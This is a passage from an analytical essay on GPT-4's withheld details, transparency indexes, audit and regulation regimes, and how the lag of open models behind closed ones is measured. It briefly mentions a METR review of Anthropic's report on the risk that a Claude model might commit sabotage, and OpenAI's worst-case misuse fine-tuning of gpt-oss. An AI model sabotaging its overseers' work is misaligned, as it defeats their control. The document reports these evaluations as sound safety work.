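When an act serves both safety and profit, an outsider cannot infer the motive from it. Cases where the two conflict give better evidence of motive.

The launch date is one such case, and the evidence is mixed. Waiting half a year cost OpenAI revenue, whereas withholding the training details cost it almost nothing. The delay is hard to explain on purely commercial grounds, although a company also has commercial reasons to fix a product that writes abusive or dangerous text. OpenAI decided against waiting a full year, which the forecasts supported but which would have cost more.

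Some of the information OpenAI withheld would have helped neither a rival nor a criminal. Stanford CRFM gave GPT-4 no credit for disclosing the wages of the people who labelled its data, the firms that employed them or the countries they worked in. OpenAI did describe some protections for these workers, including the right to turn down unpleasant tasks, so it was willing to discuss the subject when the facts were favourable.

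This suggests motives besides the two OpenAI named. Vincent raised the most obvious one, legal liability, since models like GPT-4 learn from text scraped from the web, much of it under copyright. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

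The answer about technology is fair, because a good dataset is valuable to a rival. But the legal risk was also real. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. A company facing that risk has a strong reason not to list its sources, regardless of competition or safety.

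The clearest test of whether competition and safety were the only reasons for withholding would be disclosure in confidence. A company that fears only rivals and careless developers can show the details to a trusted outsider at little risk. OpenAI promised something close to this in the GPT-4 report, but there is no public sign that it followed through.

### What secrecy costs outsiders

The most direct objection to the safety argument is that secrecy itself makes models less safe. Ben Schmidt, then vice-president of information design at Nomic AI, told Vincent that people need to know what data a model learned from to judge where it will fail. He said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had trained without snow, and that nobody outside OpenAI could find out what similar gaps GPT-4's training might have. Falcon asked how researchers were supposed to suggest fixes for a model they knew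 nothing about.

Sutskever saw "merit" in the idea that more people studying the models would lead to better safeguards, and said that OpenAI gave some academic and research institutions access for that reason. This access lets researchers see what a model does, but it does not reveal what was in the training data, which was Schmidt's complaint.

Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, examine what researchers can and cannot learn from closed models. They describe three problems:

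- **Versioning.** The developer can change a model without notice or withdraw it. On one test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 have since disappeared, so nobody can repeat the work.
- **Credit assignment.** A commercial product may wrap the model in hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. Researchers cannot tell which part produced a given answer.
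- **Information restriction.** Users usually see only the text of the answer. Many tests need the probabilities that the model gives to different possible words, for example to measure how confident it is in a medical diagnosis.

They conclude that closed models are unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains language models. A closed model can still show that a task is possible, and it can produce a solution that people then check, such as a mathematical proof.

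A fuller GPT-4 report would have solved little of this. Knowing the number of parameters doesn't stop a developer from changing the model later, and a report can't supply word probabilities for a new question. Those problems require stable versions and better access, or open weights. The missing facts matter more for other work. Researchers need the size, design and data to explain why one model outperforms another, and anyone who relies on a test score needs to know whether the test was in the training text.

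OpenAI did check for this second problem. For each exam in the GPT-4 report, it removed the questions that the model had seen in training, ran the exam again and reported the lower of the two scores. That was careful, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the check without the training data. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests, which leaves some doubt over every comparison between an open model and a closed one.

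Their index is the broadest measure of how disclosure has changed since GPT-4. In each edition the team scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about data, computing, the model and its use.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Reports that companies submitted, often with new facts |
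| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | Reports from seven companies, the team's own research on six |

The rise in 2024 owed much to the change of method, because companies made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions each after the team asked them to. The 17-point drop in 2025 was also partly due to changes in method, and not only to changes in companies' behaviour, since the team rewrote the questions, raised the standard for several of them and added companies that scored badly.

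Some of the decline in transparency was real, however. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that only 30% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI's score fell 14 points, and it was one of six companies that got no credit for disclosing basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* adds that, among the six companies in all three editions, OpenAI fell from second place to second-to-last.

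Releasing weights did not end the withholding either. The five open developers scored higher for transparency on average than the eight closed ones, but mostly because of IBM and AI21 Labs. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which make far more influential models, averaged 30. They publish their weights but disclose little about their training data, much as OpenAI disclosed little about GPT-4's.

IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, so a company can disclose nearly everything and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness in a supplier, and has no frontier model to protect, so its example is weak evidence of how much full disclosure would have hurt OpenAI in 2023.

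### Disclosure to auditors and regulators

A developer that doesn't want to publish the details can still give them to people who have a duty to check them and keep them confidential. Someone outside the company can then look for problems without rivals learning anything. Whittlestone recommended a move in this direction in 2023, saying that such decisions "shouldn't be up to individual companies" and calling for agreed rules and independent bodies to examine the risks.

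The European Union has since made part of this compulsory. Under its AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, a developer must keep technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must include the architecture and number of parameters, the training method and main design choices, where the data came from and how the developer selected it, the compute, the training time and the energy use. This list nearly matches what OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report. Officials who receive the documents must keep them confidential.

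The public is entitled to much less. The developer must publish a summary of the training content, using an official template that covers the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. Businesses that build on the model are entitled to a description of its abilities and limits, which partly addresses Schmidt's complaint. Open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation, unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

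The Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the rules took effect. Özcan and colleagues describe a voluntary code of practice that helps developers meet the requirements. So a company that released a model like GPT-4 in Europe today could still keep its size from rivals, but would have to disclose it to the regulator on request.

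The arrangement's weakness is that it depends on the AI Office to request information and understand what it receives. Outsiders will not usually know whether the office has done either.

The United States relies on voluntary testing. Under guidelines that the White House completed in August 2026, developers would submit the most capable closed models for government tests before release. The tests concern hacking ability, and nothing reported about them suggests that developers must hand over training details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the government had not published the guidelines.

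Independent auditors have gone further by agreement with the companies. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, received an unredacted report from Anthropic on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. In its review, METR (2026) summarized Anthropic's case and what the company had removed from the public version. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a wider pilot that spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from exceptions it marked, the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions, an assurance that readers of the GPT-4 report did not have.

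### Anthropic's redactions in 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic gave the same reason for withholding information that OpenAI had given in 2023. METR had used internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

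That phrase has the same ambiguity as OpenAI's sentence. Faster rivals are bad for Anthropic's business, and also for safety if the world needs time to prepare. Anthropic may well have meant both, and the redactions don't show which reason weighed more.

The redactions were handled much better than in 2023, though. METR could say publicly whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's own findings depended on the missing material. It published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is hidden and that somebody independent has seen it.

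The audit also found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which the public could not have discovered. The public version stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version was less certain, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary on the affair. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

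The difference matters because Anthropic had tied an early warning threshold to this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Confidential disclosure therefore achieved some of what its supporters hope for. But the public still had to take METR's word for the conclusion, and Anthropic kept the right to decide what METR could publish. An auditor that needs a company's cooperation for its next assessment also has some reason to avoid conflict with that company, even if its staff are honest.

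Companies may be able to publish some facts with little harm. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, proposes that they start with the training compute of each model. She quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that "the public deserves to know what is going on". Training compute is a good candidate because regulators already base thresholds on it and rivals can use it for little besides budgeting. It still has some competitive value, since a rival who knows both the compute and the test scores can work out how efficient a company's methods have become and whether it is worth trying to copy them.

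### Sutskever's forecast

In March 2023, Sutskever told Vincent that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

Less than two years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, disagreed. He was answering questions on Reddit just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness and that he favoured publishing more research. Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025) gives a fuller version of his answer, in which he added that "not everyone at OpenAI shares this view" and that a new open-source strategy was not the company's highest priority.

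In August 2025 OpenAI released two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Both are mixtures of experts, one with about 117 billion parameters and the other with about 21 billion. OpenAI published their architecture and the number of chip-hours it took to train the larger one, the kinds of details it had withheld for GPT-4. It described the training data only in general terms.

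This reversed the policy on weights, and the timing suggests that competition had much to do with it. Competition was a reason for withholding in 2023, but by 2025 developers around the world were building on free Chinese models, which made it a reason for releasing weights.

The release was less of a reversal on safety. Beforehand, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that the result stayed below its own threshold for high risk. It also kept its most capable models closed. These decisions were consistent with the threshold view that Sutskever, who had left the company by then, gave at Stanford.

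Governments have not found the matter obvious either. Özcan and colleagues report that 64 signatories endorsed a declaration in favour of open-source AI at the Paris summit in February 2025, although the United States and Britain did not sign. Özcan and colleagues want developers to show that a model is safe enough before opening it, which is roughly Sutskever's threshold plus a procedure for applying it.

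The question became urgent in Washington in the summer of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new version of its Kimi model. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), drawing on Axios, reports that officials were considering regulatory pressure, limits on government purchases and cybersecurity warnings, each of which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, says Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

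The testing guidelines that followed in August were less strict for open models than for closed ones. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that open models from American companies were exempt. This is close to the opposite of what Sutskever expected. It is also odd on safety grounds, because a company can fix or withdraw a closed model after release, but not an open one. Officials may have noticed the problem, since PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported nine days later that the White House was preparing to include powerful open models in the tests.

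Sutskever's forecast about opinion has failed so far. Three and a half years on, it is not obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is unwise, and the United States does not officially discourage it. The main worry there has been about models from China. His underlying view, that releasing a model becomes irresponsible once it is capable enough, is harder to test because he never said how capable that is. Any model released without disaster can therefore count as below the threshold. If such a threshold exists, governments would have to act before a developer crosses it. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of the weights once they are public, and that export controls can work only at earlier or narrower points in the chain.

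## What it means for an open model to catch up

Both of OpenAI's reasons depend on the assumption that withholding the details would keep rivals behind for longer. Testing that assumption requires a measure of how far behind they were, and published measures differ widely, as they do for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released on 23 July 2024. TIME, citing research by Epoch AI, reported in November 2024 that the model took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it 71 days behind. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave a figure of 19.7 months in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

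The end date is the same in all three cases, so the whole difference comes from where the clock starts.

| Figure | Clock starts | Closed model released that day | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.7 months | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5, in ChatGPT | Time to match |
| About 16 months | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | Time to match |
| 71 days | 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model | Lag at release |

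### Time to match and lag at release

Time to match begins with a closed model and runs until an open model scores at least as well:

time to match = (first date an open model reaches the closed model's score) − (closed model's release date)

Lag at release begins with an open model and looks back. Raschka takes the day on which the weights became public and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score:

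lag at release = (open model's release date) − (first date a closed model reached the open model's score)

The time to match and the lag at release are equal if the open model's score is exactly the same as the older closed model's. Usually the open model scores higher, so the search backwards stops at a newer closed model. If the older closed model was the first to reach its own score, the lag at release can't be longer than the time to match, and it can be much shorter.

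Lag at release also describes only one day, and the lag grows afterwards. By Raschka's count, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. An average over every day in a period includes this growth, so it will tend to be longer than an average over release days.

A score gap is the difference in points between the best closed and best open model on a given day. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the gap was 29 points. Points do not convert into months at a fixed rate, because a 20-point gap may be a few months' work when closed models are improving quickly, while a two-point gap can last a year when they aren't improving.

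When people ask how far behind open models are, they often want a forecast of the time open models will take to match today's best closed model. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) separates this forward-looking gap from the backward-looking one and gets very different numbers. The backward-looking gap for the open model Kimi K3 was about five months in July 2026. Extending the trend of Chinese models gave a forward-looking gap of about 11 months between the launch of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and the first Chinese model at its level.

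How long open models took to match past closed models is an imperfect basis for forecasting how long they will take in future. The average leaves out every closed model that no open model has matched yet, so recent averages are too low.

### One scale for models from different years

Any of these measures needs scores that are comparable across years, which a single benchmark rarely provides. A test that was hard in 2023 may be so easy by 2025 that every good model gets nearly full marks. To get around this, Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a general scale of model capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

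It uses item response theory, a method that exam designers use to compare people who sat different papers. As scaling01 explains, each model gets one number for its capability and each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope is how sharply scores rise around that point. The expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

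expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 130 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 130 would score 50%, one at 140 would score 88%, and one at 150 would score 98%. Another ten points of capability could then add less than two percentage points, so the benchmark has almost stopped telling strong models apart. A harder one has to take over.

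Epoch AI fits all of these numbers at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the scores it has collected. Two models can be compared without having taken the same tests, as long as other models link the tests they did take. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a framework of this kind and notes that it makes no assumption about how capability grows with time or training compute. This matters for measuring lags because an assumed trend would partly determine the answer.

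Epoch AI's index uses an arbitrary scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, is set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch scores only models with at least four benchmark results. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time.

Scores also change when new data are added, even for models whose own results have not changed. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 156.1. In the later table, Gemini had fallen to 155.1, behind GPT-5.4. A lag that depends on a half-point difference can therefore change even when no new model has been released.

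### Why 16 months and 71 days can both be right

These are the May 2026 scores that matter for Llama 3.1 405B:

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 14 March 2023 | 125.96 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 March 2024 | 126.97 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April version) | 9 April 2024 | 127.64 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 July 2024 | 125.52 |
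| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 129.05 |

The 405-billion-parameter Llama was the first open model to score above the original GPT-4 on this index, 497 days (about 16 months) after GPT-4's release. It scored about three points higher, which matched all the progress closed models had made in the 14 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and no later model had led for much more than three months. Because the top score barely rose for most of those 16 months, Llama was also close to the newest closed models when it was released.

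On a plateau like that, a small difference in score can change lag at release by more than a year. Meta released Llama 3.1 70B on the same day as the 405B model, and it scored 3.5 points lower, just under GPT-4. GPT-4 was the first closed model to reach the 70B model's score, so the 70B model's lag at release is 497 days. The 405B model's lag is 33 days, because the first closed model with a higher score is Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored only 0.14 points below the 405B model. If a refit of the index reversed that order, the 405B model's lag would become 71 days, the same as Raschka's figure.

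scaling01 treats this problem as unavoidable, because an open model nearly always lands between two closed ones. Counting from the closed model just above it makes the lag too short, and counting from the one just below makes it too long. For Llama 3.1 405B the ECI gives a range of 33 to 71 days, so Raschka's number is at the long end.

### Whether the chart's starting date produced the 71 days

The 71-day lag may result from where Raschka's chart begins. The chart starts in May 2024, the month GPT-4o came out, and Llama 3.1 405B was released exactly 71 days after GPT-4o, on 23 July 2024. If the data on closed models start with GPT-4o, 71 days is the longest lag the chart could give any model released that day, and a model that had only just reached GPT-4's level would get the same lag.

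No closed model had reached Llama's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) before May 2024. The best closed model before then, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 1.4 points lower. Extending the chart back to 2023 would therefore not change the measured lag.

Raschka, though, used a different scale, the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's older Intelligence Index gives the opposite result. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used the older index and found that DeepSeek V3, an open model from December 2024, had only reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. DeepSeek V3 had beaten every earlier open model in the data, presumably including Llama 3.1 405B. If so, Claude 3 Opus was ahead of Llama on that index, and Llama's lag at release was at least 141 days.

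The ECI is probably the better guide in this case. yaroslavvb warns that the Intelligence Index relies on today's hard tests, and that models from 2023 all score so low on them that their order is partly noise. Models from early 2024 probably have some of the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate, so it works more like the ECI than the Intelligence Index does. The 71-day figure is therefore probably about right, but "at least 71 days" would be safer to quote.

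### The figure measured from GPT-3.5

Cloutier and colleagues divide the history of language models into eras and measure the catch-up time in each from the era's first important closed model. For the first era they chose GPT-3.5 Turbo and four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). They set the era's best result on each benchmark to 100 and averaged the four scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7, and Meta's Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, scored 39.9. Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap with a score of 86.

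The 19.7-month lag for GPT-3.5 looks implausible next to Epoch AI's 16 months for GPT-4, because GPT-3.5 was much weaker and open models should have matched it sooner. It is longer because both lags end with the same Llama model and GPT-3.5's started three and a half months earlier. Llama's score of 86 against GPT-3.5's 75.7 also suggests that it passed GPT-3.5's level by a wide margin, and that a weaker open model could have done so earlier.

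Other open models matched GPT-3.5 sooner on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI scores two late versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 117.9 and 114.2. Stability AI's Stable Beluga 2 had passed the lower score by July 2023, and Mixtral 8x22B, from the French company Mistral, passed the higher one in April 2024. Open models therefore took between 8 and 17 months from ChatGPT's launch to match GPT-3.5, depending on the version. The 19.7-month figure is best read as the time until an open model in a small, hand-picked group was clearly better than GPT-3.5, and it has no bearing on how long GPT-4's lead lasted.

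### How close is close enough

The calculations so far compare single scores without accounting for uncertainty, which is often larger than the differences between scores. The ECI's range for Llama 3.1 405B is 126.5 to 133.6, and its range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 127.6 to 135.6.

Epoch AI builds the uncertainty into its own estimate, which it last published for January to May 2026. It works through the period one day at a time:

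1. Find the open model with the highest ECI score available by that day.
2. Compare it with each closed model that had held the top score in the past.
3. Find the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than this open model.
4. Count the days since then, and average the results over the whole period.

The third step estimates uncertainty by bootstrapping. Epoch AI draws many new datasets at random from its benchmark scores, with repeats allowed, and refits the whole index to each one. An open model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. The comparison is paired, with both scores taken from the same refit, so random variation in the sampling that raises or lowers every model together does not affect the result.

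Under this rule, the average lag was four months. Epoch AI also reports that the average rises to six months if the open model's central estimate has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Both calculations use the same models and test scores, so the extra two months come from the stricter definition of "level".

The 5% rule is generous to open models because it treats a failure to prove a difference as equality. An open model can lose in 94% of the samples and still count as having caught up. Having less data also tends to shorten the measured lag, because it makes the scores less certain. The strict rule can be too harsh on open models, since trailing by a tenth of a point can keep a model from counting as caught up. Epoch AI quotes both figures, which is more honest than choosing one.

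For Llama 3.1 405B, the choice of rule has little effect on time to match but could eliminate the lag on its release day. Alibaba's open model Qwen2-72B scored 125.7 in June 2024, a quarter of a point below GPT-4, and would almost certainly pass the 5% test. Time to match would then fall from 16 months to a little under 15. Llama was less than a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model when Llama was released, so its lag on that day may well have been zero under the 5% rule.

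Cloutier and colleagues also count a slightly lower score as a match, but they state no rule for how close it must be. They describe DeepSeek V3, with a composite score of 94.1, as matching GPT-4o, which scored 95.5.

### Which test, and who has seen the questions

How far open models trail depends on the task. Epoch AI's general estimate for 2026 was four months, but it found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture.

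Even two general indexes can give very different lags for the same open model, and neither consistently gives the shorter one. scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 1.2 and 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind on the ECI. More than half of the Intelligence Index's weight went to agent tasks and short programming problems, at which Kimi K3 was especially good, and the index did not account for benchmark difficulty. DeepSeek V3 had a longer lag on the Intelligence Index, at 9.8 months. Its ECI score put it about three and a half months behind at release, measured from the release of OpenAI's o1-preview.

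GPT-4's lead does hold on at least one test outside these indexes. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, it took more than a year for Meta's 405-billion-parameter model to match GPT-4.

Benchmarks also differ in whether developers can see the questions. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are secret, than their public scores suggest. Public questions can leak into the training text, as happened with GPT-3 and GPT-4, but a developer can also train a model for a public test without copying its questions. Cloutier and colleagues describe how easily a company can build many training tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, which raises the model's score more than its usefulness.

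Closed developers can do all of this too, so it distorts the measured lag only if open developers do more of it. Epoch AI thinks they plausibly do, which would make lags measured on public tests too short. One reason would be that a newcomer with few paying customers depends more on published scores to get noticed.

Private tests can instead make an open model look worse than it is. To keep the questions secret, testers may avoid sending them to the model's own developer and run the model through an outside hosting company, which may have set it up badly. I would still trust a private result over a public one when they conflict, but cheating may not explain all of the difference.

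### Which version, and which date

GPT-4 had several versions, so whether an open model has caught up can depend on which version it is compared with. Epoch AI scores the March 2023 version at 126.0 and the June 2023 version at 121.8, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. It scores the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI also sold under the GPT-4 name, at 127.6.

An open model needed only a small improvement to beat the June version. Llama 3 70B beat it on 18 April 2024, ten months after its release and three months before Llama 3.1 405B came out. Measured from GPT-4 Turbo's April version, the time to match is only three and a half months. Someone who wants a particular answer can get it by choosing which version of GPT-4 to measure from. The March version is the right one for judging the technical report, because OpenAI released it with the report.

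Cloutier and colleagues ran most of their tests themselves in 2026, when the early versions of GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so they must have tested a later version than the one whose launch date they counted from.

The last choice is whether to date a model from its release or from the end of its training. Cloutier and colleagues count 218 days between the two for GPT-4. Counting from the end of GPT-4's training would lengthen its lead over Llama 3.1 405B from 16 months to more than 23. A fair comparison would also need the date Meta finished training Llama, since open developers test their models before release too.

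The delay between the end of training and release also affects comparisons between years. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of 114 days, assuming that training of the related Mythos model ended in mid-February. If both estimates are right, counting from release leaves out about seven months of OpenAI's technical lead in 2023 and less than four months of Anthropic's in 2026. Lags based on public releases would then understate how much faster open developers have become. Raschka similarly cautions that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private.

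Which date to count from depends on the purpose. A government that wants to know how far the best laboratories are ahead of open models should count from the end of training, if it can find that date. The release date is better for judging the effect of OpenAI's secrecy, because OpenAI would have published the missing details in March 2023 at the earliest, and withholding them could not have slowed anyone down before then.

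## How open models reached GPT-4's level

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the strongest open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) was the largest version of Meta's first LLaMA, released less than three weeks earlier. Epoch AI scores that model at 109.3 and GPT-4 at 126.0. Open developers closed the gap in about 16 months, and by the end of 2024 their best model scored seven points higher than GPT-4.

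The table follows the chase through six releases. The brackets give Epoch AI's confidence interval for each score.

| Model | Released | Months after GPT-4 | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March version | 14 March 2023 | 0 | Withheld | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 (121.5–134.0) |
| GPT-4, June version | 13 June 2023 | 3 | Withheld | About 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 121.8 (119.1–125.7) |
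| Llama 2 70B | 18 July 2023 | 4 | 70 billion | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.1 (109.1–116.8) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 9 | 47 billion, 13 billion active | 7.7 × 10²³ | 117.7 (114.6–121.4) |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 13 | 70 billion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 122.7 (120.5–126.6) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 16 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.1 (126.5–133.6) |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19 September 2024 | 18 | 72 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.4 (124.9–133.2) |
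| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 21 | 671 billion, 37 billion active | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 (130.2–137.9) |

The compute figure for GPT-4 is a rough outside estimate. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the true figure could be less than half the central estimate or more than double it.

### 2023: level with GPT-3.5

Llama 2 70B scored almost 13 points below GPT-4 on the ECI and about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 112.9. By that measure, Cloutier and colleagues are generous in describing it as the first open model that "approached the frontier". Epoch AI also found that the model got 25% of GPQA Diamond questions right, the same as guessing would achieve with four possible answers per question.

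Meta published enough about Llama 2 for outsiders to estimate its training compute in two ways. Multiplying 70 billion parameters by 2 trillion tokens, and by six FLOP per parameter per token, gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported 1.72 million chip-hours, which come to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP if the chips ran at 40% of their maximum speed. Because the two estimates are close, the Llama 2 figure is one of the more reliable in the table.

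More compute did not guarantee a better model. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B, which was trained with almost five times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. It scored 111.1, two points below Llama 2 70B, although the confidence intervals overlap.

Mistral did better with Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has eight experts, and two of them process each token. Mixtral has about 47 billion parameters, rather than the 56 billion that its name suggests and Epoch AI's table lists, because the experts share the rest of the network. Only 13 billion are active for each token, so Mixtral needs about a fifth of the computation that Llama 2 70B does to process the same text. It scored 4.6 points higher than Llama 2 70B and matched the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Mistral did not say how many tokens it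 trained Mixtral on, and Epoch AI labels its own estimate of the training compute speculative.

Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, had scored 117.4 a month earlier. By the end of 2023, two small companies had models at roughly the level of GPT-3.5, but both models were more than eight points short of GPT-4.

### Spring 2024: the gap narrows

Llama 3 70B had the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. That is more than 200 tokens per parameter, ten times the ratio the Chinchilla rule recommends. Llama 3 70B scored 9.5 points higher than Llama 2 70B, about twice Mixtral's gain over the same model.

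Its compute is less certain than Llama 2's. The parameter and token counts give 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the reported chip-hours give 9.8 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI took the geometric mean of the two. So an outside estimate can be off by a fifth or more even when a developer publishes the main facts.

Several other developers came close to GPT-4 that spring:

- **Mixtral 8x22B** came out on 17 April, the day before Llama 3 70B, and scored 121.2.
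- **DeepSeek-V2** followed on 7 May with 124.4. It is a mixture of experts with 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 8.1 trillion tokens. This took about 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4.
- **Qwen2-72B**, from Alibaba, scored 125.7 on 7 June, using about a seventh of GPT-4's estimated compute.
- **Gemma 2 27B**, from Google, scored 122.5 on 24 June.

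Open models reached GPT-4's level over several releases. Between April and June, they moved from just above the June version of GPT-4 to just below the higher-ranked March version.

### Thirteen months or sixteen

Open models took about 13 months to match the score of GPT-4's June version and about 16 months to match that of its March version. Both periods start on 14 March 2023, when the March version became available, because it already scored higher than the June version. In Epoch AI's table, Llama 3 70B was the first open model to pass the June version's 121.8, 401 days after that date, and Llama 3.1 405B was the first to pass the March version's 126.0.

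OpenAI's technical report describes the March version, which is a reason to prefer the 16-month figure. But the March version's score is less certain than the June version's. Its confidence interval is 12.5 points wide, almost twice as wide as the June version's, and stretches from below Llama 3 70B's score to above DeepSeek-V3's. Llama 3.1 405B's central estimate is about three points higher than the March version's, but their intervals overlap heavily. Llama 3.1 405B is much more clearly ahead of the June version, because its whole interval is above that version's.

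If OpenAI's June update left GPT-4's real ability about the same, the best guess for that ability is the range where the two intervals overlap, 121.5 to 125.7. Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen2-72B all scored in that range or slightly above it. If the update made GPT-4 worse, the higher March score is the one open models had to match. We can't tell from the scores which is true, so "13 to 16 months" is more accurate than either number alone.

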